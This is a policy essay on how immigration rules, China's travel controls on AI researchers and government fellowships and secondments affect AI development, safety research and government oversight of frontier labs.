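A little experimental evidence suggests that people take fewer risks when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The results did not support the preregistered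 hypotheses. Players' choices did not differ detectably between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose.

The result about being ahead comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player's own last choice had been unsafe, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. The more reliable finding was that players took risks after seeing their opponent do so. These results give only weak support to the argument for open admission, and a lead could be worse than no lead if it provokes a rival into taking risks.

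### Would refusals slow the work or move it?

Some arguments for immigration also support refusing researchers in order to slow AI. *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, an education company, says that tighter visas harm innovation worldwide as well as American competitiveness. If that is right, refusals slow AI. But the studies of H-1B limits and of scientists who had to go home suggest that much of the work moves abroad instead, particularly when researchers have good options there.

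Even a real loss of researchers might slow AI development only slightly. In Gan's model, if every lab cut capability research from 50% to 49% of its computing power, a 2% reduction in research computing, the takeoff period would last about three days longer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the upper end of Gan's range, his figures imply that the cut would lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. Losing 2% of the world's capability researchers might have a larger or smaller effect, since people and chips are not interchangeable, but a visa policy that removed 2% of them from the field altogether would be drastic.

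Open admission has a similar problem as a way to slow China. The number of NeurIPS authors working in China grew by about 7,800 in three years, according to the earlier estimate from the Carnegie figures. Drawing 1,000 more of them to the United States would offset less than five months of that growth.

A ban on AI work by visa holders would also be hard to define. One participant in *Immigration policy that could slow AI* points out that a simple regression counts as machine learning, so a consulate might reject an economist who ran one. A foreign engineer who kept to permitted work could still free an American colleague to work on AI. Another participant cites the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that limits on migration push companies to automate jobs, such as lorry driving, that foreigners would willingly do. A general cut in immigration might therefore increase the demand for AI.

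### Know-how and retaliation

Some foreign researchers do steal technology. *Misguided Immigration Policies Endangering America's AI Edge*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts this but doubts that "extreme vetting" can find the few who do. Kraus would rather have companies tighten their security and screen their staff. He also argues that China is already so close behind that copying can help it only a little. This is a fair response to the worry about espionage, but it weakens the safety case for admitting researchers, because a country with a narrow lead has little time to be careful.

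Refusing people after they have trained can spread know-how too. Neufeld's example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied at Caltech and MIT and went home when he couldn't get a green card. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, later used his research in 5G, which Neufeld blames on American immigration policy. But Arikan went to Turkey, not China, and he published his method, so Huawei could have used it wherever he lived. Visas matter more for unpublished know-how, and a green card is a better way to keep that in the country than a refusal.

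Rival governments seem unlikely to retaliate over ordinary work visas, which are hardly an aggressive bid for dominance. A military recruiting programme would look more like one. Rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists* proposes that the defence department identify foreign scientists and support their visa applications. The project is named after the American operation that brought in German scientists after the Second World War. A rival government would probably respond by keeping more of its own researchers at home long before it resorted to sabotage.

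### Foreign researchers in AI safety

Visa rules matter to safety research because many people who enter the field are foreigners. The closest figure to a count comes from MATS, a research programme that has trained more than 500 people for AI safety work since 2021. *Applying to MATS* says roughly 50% of the programme's fellows are international and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The 50% figure is only a rough guide to the share of American safety researchers who need visas, because "international" is not the same as born abroad and MATS runs in London as well as Berkeley.

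*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a notice for applicants, offers London as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa. A three-month fellowship can move abroad fairly easily, but a permanent job on a particular team often can't. In *Immigration policy that could slow AI*, one participant says that visa problems have forced many unusually valuable people in the field out of Berkeley, but this is one person's impression, given without names or numbers.

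Researchers without an employer may not qualify for a visa. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a Canadian who does safety research independently found that the special US visas open to Canadians required a job. The researcher could move to London for two years without one, but had no assurance of being able to stay longer.

Broader surveys suggest these complaints are common across AI. Kraus cites a 2021 survey in which 69% of AI researchers based in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research there. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) found that researchers living in the United States were more likely than those elsewhere to report such problems. Neither result separates safety researchers from other AI researchers.

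### What would a safety visa test?

Existing schemes and proposals for AI visas choose people on grounds other than safety. Britain's scheme selects them by employer. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) reports that each company backed by the state's Sovereign AI fund can get up to ten visas, with decisions promised within one working day. The government pays costs of £3,000 to £14,000 per person. The Tony Blair Institute wants a wider AI talent visa whose holders could change jobs and move between universities and industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair calls for UK to create new ‘global talent AI visa’*.

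In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a visa for founders of AI firms. They would need significant American investment, premises in a designated development zone and at least five American hires in the first year. The Niskanen Center's *Congress should create a new visa for AI talent from NATO allies* uses nationality as the test. In Rebuilding.tech's plan, the defence department picks the people. None of these tests would distinguish safety researchers from capability researchers.

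A safety visa could use a list of approved employers, but the list would leave out independent researchers, and approving a whole frontier lab would let in its capability staff. Assessing each job instead would let in a lab's safety team without its capability staff. Officials would then have to check that the job stayed the same, and a researcher who fell out with her manager could lose her job and, with it, the right to remain. Letting visa holders move freely between approved safety jobs would reduce that risk.

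Some researchers would still change fields. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes three former fellows who reported working on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic, one working on pre-training and the other on both pre-training and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). The third was helping start-ups that aim to make AI safer, which shows how hard it can be to classify a job as either safety or capabilities work.

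### One visa, two researchers

Suppose two Chinese researchers, Wei and Jing, receive H-1B visas and join the same American lab, where Wei improves training methods and Jing tests models for hidden goals. Without the visas, both would work in Beijing.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, Wei would do 90% as much capability research in Beijing as in America, and that neither lab would hire someone else in his place. Of every 100 units of research he does in America, 90 have moved from Beijing and 10 are new to the world. The 10 new units leave less time for safety work. Moving the other 90 might help, if American labs would use a lead to be more cautious. For admitting Wei to make AI safer overall, each unit moved would have to do at least a ninth as much good as each new unit does harm. If he would be only half as productive in Beijing, each unit moved would have to do at least as much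 good as each new unit does harm. If American labs would use a lead only to go faster, admitting him makes AI more dangerous in both cases.

The other routes matter less for him, or could make AI either safer or less safe. He might take know-how home, or get a green card and found a rival lab. He adds little to the government's capacity to oversee AI, since many federal jobs are closed to temporary visa holders. He also depends on one employer, which makes it riskier for him to refuse an unsafe order.

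That dependence matters more for Jing, whose job is to find reasons not to release a model. In other respects, her visa looks much better. She can test unreleased models that she could not have examined from Beijing, and if she later goes home, she will mostly take knowledge of how to make AI safer. The proposed H-1B fee could still keep her out. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it would exempt non-profit research organisations but not companies, so the lab would pay the same fee for Jing as for Wei.

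Jing's visa could do harm if she switched to capability research. Gan doesn't compare the two kinds of work directly, but his formulas imply that, at the model's starting point, a little extra computing power reduces risk about ten times as much in safety research as it raises it in capability research, largely because the model's labs devote ten times as much to capability. If the same ratio held for people, and Jing would have done nothing relevant in Beijing, her visa would reduce risk on average unless she had more than a 90% chance of switching. If she would have done half as much safety work there, that threshold would fall to about 45%. The MATS figures suggest that most people like her stay in safety research, so her visa fairly clearly reduces risk. Whether Wei's visa does depends on whether the American government would use a lead to slow its own labs down.

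## How does China restrict its AI researchers' travel, and with what effect?

The case for Jing's visa assumed that China would let her leave. Since early 2026, Chinese officials have told some AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies that they need approval before travelling abroad. China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state firms, but extending such controls to private companies is unusual. Almost everything outsiders know about the approval requirement comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Separately, new rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow ministries to ban people who break technology-export law from leaving the country. News coverage tends to treat the approval requirement and the new rules as one policy, but they cover different people, and only the text of the new rules is public.

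### From advice to held passports

On 1 March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This was advice rather than a ban, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials feared that researchers might give away sensitive information or that American companies might buy valuable technology, according to a summary in The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

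Reports about DeepSeek followed later that month. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* said company executives had imposed new restrictions on some of its AI research staff. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had taken the passports of key research staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. The Decoder could not establish how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees at the time the restrictions affected, or whether the government had ordered the restrictions.

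The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, describes the same events of March 2025 as the earlier account. It says that DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports "in March", which a reader could take to mean March 2026. But it places this shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir, and R1 came out in January 2025.

### The Manus founders

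The best-documented case of a ban on leaving China involves Manus, a company that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Manus started in China, then moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for about $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, summoned two of the founders to Beijing, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao. Officials questioned them about investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving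 China*. The Financial Times cited three people with knowledge of the matter and reported no charges.

On 27 April the NDRC announced an order to undo the sale, which the Chinese newspaper Global Times confirms in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore (RTP, *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. In about December, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* described the founders as "temporarily barred", which suggests that the ban has ended.

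The ban gave China leverage over a company that was otherwise hard to reach because it had an American owner and an office in Singapore. It lasted at least five months and seems to have ended at about the time the sale was reversed. Officials may have used the ban to force the reversal, or they may only have wanted the two founders available as witnesses during an investigation. The timing fits both explanations. Either way, a founder abroad who receives a similar summons now has a good reason not to go.

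### Who needs approval?

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some people who do advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Some AI engineers already had to report their trips but didn't necessarily need permission. The Straits Times, which carried the story, says that those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Officials choose them by how important they are to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people were affected, which jobs might be added or exactly which authorities give approval.

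On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel controls to the families of certain AI and chip executives. Spouses and children now need Beijing's approval even for short trips if the executive's work is "considered paramount to state security", according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add others to the list. It was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone whose own travel needs approval.

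Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions about either. Many other outlets have repeated the story, but they add little confirmation because they typically cite Bloomberg instead of adding their own sources, as Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* does. Such controls still quite likely exist, since China has placed similar ones on state employees for years, and the reports about DeepSeek came from different journalists.

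### What the published rules allow

State Council Order 841 is a regulation of 19 articles that China published on 31 July 2026. Most of it has nothing to do with AI. It covers travel warnings, false visa applications and agents who handle travel documents. Article 4, in the translation published as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets authorities ban a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

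- The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities may impose a ban of six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. A central government department or the person's provincial government may impose a ban of the same length, starting on the person's return to China.
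- The person has violated export controls, technology-trade rules or "other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another central department may impose a ban, and the article sets no limit on its length.

The authority must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. It may skip both steps if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and authorities are likely to claim this often in cases about technology.

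Commentators disagree about how much the order changes. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say it creates no new system of exit approval and authorities may not restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese centre that advises exporters, links Article 4 to the Manus case. It reads the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific trade rule has been broken.

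Song and Guan's reading is closer to the text, which requires a violation. But that requirement may not protect anyone in practice, because Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets the government stop any citizen from leaving who "may endanger national security or interests". Officials could have used it against the Manus founders months before Order 841 existed, and they could use it against a researcher who has broken no rule.

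The technology-related ground for restricting travel is also expanding, because it depends on other regulations that China is now tightening. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, exports of six would be banned and exports of the other 17 would need a licence. The controls could cover a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations or if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns). The core technology includes the model's weights, design, source code and training methods, some of which an experienced engineer knows from memory.

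The list was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way, since the day of the announcement. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the events that require registration include a change that puts Chinese technology under a foreign owner, which is roughly what happened at Manus. A founder who now sold to a foreign buyer without registering would appear to break a technology-export rule and so risk a ban under Article 4.

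Another set of rules, which covers Chinese investment abroad, took effect on 1 December. According to Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*, the consultancy Eurasia Group sees them partly as an attempt to stop critical technology and talent from leaving. However, the rules regulate investments and don't directly stop employees from travelling abroad.

### How approval differs from a ban

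People under an exit ban can't lawfully leave China, and border officers will stop them, but people who only need approval may travel if officials agree. Bloomberg therefore describes the family rule as "not an outright ban".

The difference also affects enforcement. Song and Guan explain, in a passage about public officials, that travelling without an employer's approval is generally an internal matter. Border officers can stop the traveller only if an authority with the legal power to impose a formal ban has done so and notified them. If the same holds at private firms, an engineer with a passport but no approval could perhaps get through border control, though she might face consequences when she returned. An employer who keeps her passport can prevent her from leaving without any formal ban.

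| | Exit ban for a technology violation | Approval requirement at private firms | Passport held by employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published text of Order 841 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Press reports, mainly about DeepSeek |
| Who decides | Commerce ministry or another central department | Authorities that the reports do not name | The employer, perhaps on official guidance |
| Criterion | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | The person's importance to the country | Apparently a key research role |
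| Position without a decision | The person may travel | The person may not travel | The person has no passport to travel with |
| Reasons and appeal | Written reasons and a way to object, with a security exception | None reported | None reported |

The approval requirement may be worse for researchers than it sounds. The government has to justify a ban, at least on paper, but an official can stop a conference trip without giving a reason, by answering too late.

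### Similar rules elsewhere

Taiwan has the closest published equivalent. In 2022 it amended its law on relations with mainland China to cover people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding. They need approval to visit the mainland during that work and for three years afterwards, and can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million for going without it. The government publishes the list of technologies, which includes advanced chipmaking. The law restricts only travel to the mainland.

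South Korea relies more on employment contracts. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries, companies can agree with designated specialists to limit their work for foreign competitors. A company that fears a leak can also ask the government for information about a specialist's travel. Ordinary non-compete clauses serve a similar purpose, but courts can be slow to enforce them. In February 2024 a Seoul court barred a former researcher at SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker, from working for its American rival Micron. He had left in July 2022 under a two-year non-compete clause, so the order covered only the last five months of the restriction.

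The United States restricts what people work on rather than where they travel. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain factories in China, even if nothing they supply comes from America. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere, as well as anyone in the United States. Within days, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later the US government exempted people working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The rule then applied mainly to Americans working for Chinese firms, some of whom had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship or permanent residency.

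The American rule took effect quickly because a few companies employ most of the people it covers and had strong reasons to obey. It would be harder to apply to AI research, where an American can help a Chinese lab remotely. It also leaves people free to visit China, speak at conferences and change jobs within the law. China's informal controls are broader than all three foreign systems in some respects. They apply to short trips and, as far as the reports show, to every destination, and no published list shows who is covered.

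### Does it keep researchers in China?

Travel controls make it harder for a listed person to emigrate, but no one knows how many would have left without them. The high share of Chinese graduates who work in China is poor evidence of the controls' effect, because most of them chose to work there before Bloomberg first reported the controls.

A little evidence suggests that the controls also discourage people from coming back. Several new arrivals in Singapore told Hindustan Times that they wouldn't return to China because of reports that the restrictions now covered relatives. One called China "suffocating". They had already left, so they are hardly representative, and they were reacting to news reports rather than their own experience of the rules. They also had commercial reasons to go. One Singapore company in the same article expected investors in America to value it at ten to 15 times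 what it would fetch in China.

Even weak deterrence could cancel out the gain. In the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, ten of 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations went home over about six years. At that rate, the roughly 1,500 researchers with Chinese first degrees in the American part of the Carnegie sample would produce about 25 returnees a year. If the controls deterred a fifth of them, China would lose five researchers a year and would have to stop five listed people a year from emigrating to make up the number. The five it kept would probably be more valuable at first, because officials select for importance. But ambitious students can also see from this selection that succeeding in China may mean losing the freedom to travel.

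Bloomberg suggests that the policy may push engineers with global ambitions to leave earlier in their careers. This is conjecture, but reasonable. Hindustan Times describes founders who now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese state grants to build abroad from the start, but it attributes this mostly to access to American money. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that returns to China now seem to be "one way journeys". If Chinese researchers abroad agree with him, China will find it harder to recruit them through measures such as the K visa.

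Travel restrictions will also affect emigration sooner than recruitment. A cancelled trip has an immediate effect, but if a 20-year-old chooses a doctorate in Singapore over one in Beijing, no lab will be affected for years. Early results will therefore probably make the policy look more successful than it is.

### Leaks, conferences and safety talks

Travel controls probably do more to prevent poaching than leaks. A foreign lab can't easily employ someone who can't leave China, at least for in-person work, but an engineer can reveal a training method without leaving the country. Song and Guan warn companies that remote access, cloud storage and even conversations may transfer controlled technology across the border. Chinese labs also publish many of their models' weights, so travel controls protect only what the labs haven't published. That may well be valuable, because model training depends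 heavily on tacit knowledge.

Fewer trips abroad also mean that Chinese researchers learn less from foreign colleagues. A researcher in Hangzhou can read a conference paper, but she may not hear its author explain which experiments failed. This would somewhat slow Chinese research on both AI capabilities and safety.

The effect on safety talks could be larger, because they depend on a few senior people, who are the most likely to be on the list. A meeting can lose a lot when even one of them stays at home. For example, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. That was before the first report of any travel advice, and there is no evidence that officials stopped him.

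Organisers can partly get round the problem by meeting in China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, met in Shanghai in July 2025. But some foreigners may be nervous about going. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the range of people China could stop from leaving "could be quite wide". He cited Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026 in a case unrelated to AI (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Beijing could also approve travel for official talks while refusing it for informal ones. Chinese researchers would then still appear at summits, but officials would have chosen most of them, and they would have good reason to keep to the official position.

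Keeping a capability researcher in Beijing has the opposite effect on overall AI safety to giving Wei a visa, so whether it helps also depends on how American labs would use a lead. The effect of stopping Jing from leaving is easier to judge, because her safety research benefits from access to unreleased American models. An exit control that stops her probably makes AI more dangerous, and officials who list researchers by national importance have no reason to exempt her.

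### Leaving as a check on an employer

An engineer's power to refuse unsafe work depends partly on being able to leave. Outsiders can also learn from an engineer's departure. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risks.

A DeepSeek engineer subject to China's travel controls could still resign and move to Alibaba, and competition between Chinese labs would give her some bargaining power. But she would lose the option of a foreign job, and changing employers might not take her off the list, because officials list people individually. She would also lose the chance to speak from abroad, where Chinese authorities have less power over her. Even if she managed to leave, controls on her family might keep her husband and children in China, which would weaken the protection of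 being abroad.

Any estimate of how often this would matter is a guess. There is no reported case of a Chinese engineer who wanted to leave over safety and could not. Most resignations anywhere have more to do with pay or projects than with danger, and a Chinese employee who criticised her company in public would face other risks besides a travel ban. Losing this check probably matters most in unusual cases, such as when a lab conceals a dangerous test result and a single person with direct knowledge could make a large difference.

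### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty does not fully bind China. Human Rights Watch also relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which contains the same right and, in the organization's view, reflects customary international law.

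A state may restrict this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must be non-discriminatory, proportionate to its aim, and the least restrictive measure that would achieve it.

In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said that preventing someone from leaving a country merely because they hold state secrets would fail the test. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), after Russia refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket and space company. The court pointed out that he could have passed on confidential information without going abroad. Its judgments don't bind China, but the reasoning applies just as well to AI engineers, who could send information over the internet.

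The Chinese government says Order 841 will protect travellers' lawful rights as well as "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) adds that the rules respond to new challenges from China's opening to the world. The commerce ministry also appealed to AI safety in defending the draft export list, saying the controls would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. Safety is a plausible reason to restrict technology that helps people attack computer systems, but a much weaker reason to control every trip by a person who could train a better chatbot.

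Human Rights Watch argues that China's existing laws are too vague to meet the international standard. It wants authorities to explain how a particular person's departure would harm national security. Its criticism predates the 2026 controls on AI staff and mainly concerns passport applicants from certain regions, along with teachers, hospital workers and other public employees who must hand in their passports. The argument still applies to Article 12(5), which officials could use against AI researchers.

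Order 841 is better in that it links technology bans to a violation and normally requires written reasons, but its open-ended bans and its exception for secrecy are harder to defend. The informal approval system has a more basic problem because, if the reports are accurate, people lose the freedom to travel under criteria that no published law sets out, and they may have no way to object.

The controls on relatives are the hardest to justify as protection for technology. A chip executive's teenage daughter is unlikely to know how his factory works, so stopping her from traveling protects the technology only by giving her father a reason to return when he goes abroad.

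## Can fellowships and secondments give governments enough AI expertise?

To judge a frontier lab's claims, a ministry needs people who have trained large models, and such people can usually earn far more in industry. Some will still work for a government for a year or two, so temporary postings let a state draw on people it could not hire permanently. Three kinds of temporary posting are common.

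| | Fellowship with outside funding | Temporary government appointment | Loan under a staff-exchange law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | TechCongress, Horizon | US Tech Force | Intergovernmental Personnel Act |
| Who pays | Usually a non-profit, with donors' money | The agency that hires the person | The agency and the home employer agree on a split |
| Length | Ten months to two years | One or two years | Up to two years, with a possible extension to four |
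| What the person may see and decide | Sees what the host office shares; usually only advises | Sees what the job requires; can hold official authority | Much the same as an official in that post |
| Usual next job | A policy job or a return to industry | A permanent federal job or a private company | The home employer |

### Fellows in Congress

TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices. Siegel Family Endowment (2023) describes a 12-month track for mid-career fellows and a 10-month track for early-career fellows. Fellows typically draft bills, prepare questions for hearings and explain technical claims to colleagues, but they can't vote or order a lab to hand over documents. Donors cover much of the cost, and Civic Tech Field Guide (2021) lists Knight Foundation grants of $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022.

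According to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, the programme has placed 123 fellows over 11 years, of whom 30 (24%) became full-time congressional staff. That is fewer than three people a year for a Congress with 535 voting members. The number of AI specialists among them is probably smaller, because TechCongress now also counts journalists, geneticists and economists as technologists.

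The Horizon Fellowship concentrates on AI and biotechnology, and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks, for up to two years. More than 80 fellows have taken up posts since 2022, and another 35 were due to start in 2026, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon claims that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, in a notice reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship*. That figure would include jobs at think tanks, so it isn't comparable with the 24% for TechCongress, which counts only jobs in Congress.

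The available evaluation of Horizon is favourable but weak. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written by a charity that advises donors, relies on interviews with fellows and with people who work in American policy. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. The evaluation also had no comparison group, which matters because people who apply for a fellowship in Washington already want to work there. If 60% of Horizon's fellows would have found policy jobs anyway, the programme would account for only 30 of its 90 percentage points. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better estimate of the programme's effect.

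Costs are hard to compare too. Coding it Forward, which places students and recent graduates in government offices, charges the host $25,000 per fellow, including salary. Over half of its 700 alumni work in public service or "social impact" roles. Someone with experience at a frontier lab would cost many times as much.

### The dispute over Horizon's money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon's AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading labs.

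Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

Both sides could be right. Even a programme that doesn't screen applicants for their views can end up with fellows who share its funder's worries, if such people are more likely to apply. Horizon could test this by publishing an anonymous survey that compares its fellows' views with those of rejected applicants. House guidance doesn't help much. It forbids offices to give a fellow duties that benefit her sponsor, except by broadening her knowledge. That works well enough when the sponsor is a company that wants a contract, but a foundation that wants a particular law doesn't obviously "benefit" if the law passes. An office that knows who pays for its fellow can at least allow for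 a slant.

### From the Talent Surge to Tech Force

The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people directly between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. In February 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss employees who were still on probation. New federal staff usually spend one or two years on probation, so the order hit recent AI recruits particularly hard. Others resigned. A federal judge later found the order unlawful but did not make the government reinstate the people it had dismissed. For new recruits, a nominally permanent job was little more secure than a fellowship. There are no reliable figures for how many of the 250 remain.

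Ten months after the dismissals, the same administration announced the US Tech Force, a planned group of up to 1,000 fellows. Agencies hire and pay them for one or two years, according to ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact*. At $200,000 each, a full force would cost $200 million a year in pay alone. Most recruits are early in their careers, a group the government has long struggled to attract. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports that only about 7% of federal employees are under 30. By mid-April 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, was sending agencies the names of more than 700 candidates for these jobs, according to FedScoop.

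Tech Force will probably do more to help the government use AI than to help it oversee the companies that make it. OPM's director describes the task as modernising federal technology, with placements at the health, treasury and defence departments, among others. Some of this experience would help with oversight, since an engineer who has got a model working reliably at the Treasury will be harder to mislead about what models can do. But she won't have first-hand knowledge of a frontier lab unless she has worked at one.

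In July 2025 the British government announced a fellowship that would place AI engineers in government for 12 months, supported by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The engineers would build tools for public services from openly available models like those Meta produces. The grant is small for Meta, but a government that builds its services on a company's models may find it harder to regulate that company strictly.

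### Borrowing a professor

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, national laboratories and certain non-profits. The borrowed person either takes a temporary federal appointment or stays on the home employer's payroll, and the two employers negotiate how to split the cost. Companies aren't eligible, so an agency can borrow a machine-learning professor this way but not an engineer from OpenAI.

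The law suits people who want to keep a university post. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, has long used it to borrow scientists who help choose what to fund. These secondments can be expensive because the agency often matches an academic salary and pays for travel. In 2013 the foundation's inspector general estimated that 184 borrowed scientists cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent staff would have, or roughly $36,000 each, which is a modest premium for a scarce AI expert.

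### Officials who expect to go back

The hardest conflicts of interest arise when the expert comes from a company that the government should be checking. Tech Force borrows managers from its corporate partners, which include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These managers take unpaid leave and may keep unvested stock, which they have earned but do not yet fully own. FedScoop reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved this arrangement. In June 2026 OPM said partners would also help create paths into the private sector for Tech Force alumni.

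A seconded manager with $500,000 of unvested stock would lose $25,000 if a new rule cut the share price by 5%. Her old job probably matters more to her. If she expects to return to it in a year, she has reason to avoid annoying the people who will decide her next promotion, even if she owns no stock.

US criminal law covers part of the problem. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars executive-branch officials from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, or those of an employer they have arranged to return to. The term includes contracts, investigations and rules aimed at a small, identifiable group, which could well include a rule for frontier AI developers. It doesn't include broad policy that affects the whole economy. Agencies can grant waivers. A related law, section 209, generally forbids a company to top up an official's pay for government work.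 After an official leaves government, section 207 permanently bars her from representing the company to the government on specific cases she worked on, though she may still take a job there.

So few companies train frontier models that, under these rules, an engineer on leave from one of them might have to stay out of the work for which the government needed her. The agency could waive the rule and use her knowledge, but she would still have a conflict of interest. It could instead have her teach colleagues how labs work and what to ask for, and leave decisions about particular companies to others. The law also does little about an official who has no agreement to return but hopes for an offer, and California's register of AI auditors has the same gap.

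### Sending officials to companies

Governments can also send officials to companies. An official who spends a year at one brings knowledge back and still has a government job to return to. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal employees take postings at universities, for example, but not at companies, so an official couldn't use it to work at a frontier lab. Employees who take these postings must agree to serve the government afterwards for as long as they were away. A separate law allows the Defense Department to exchange staff with companies. It also denies incoming company staff access to other firms' trade secrets that would be commercially valuable to their own employer.

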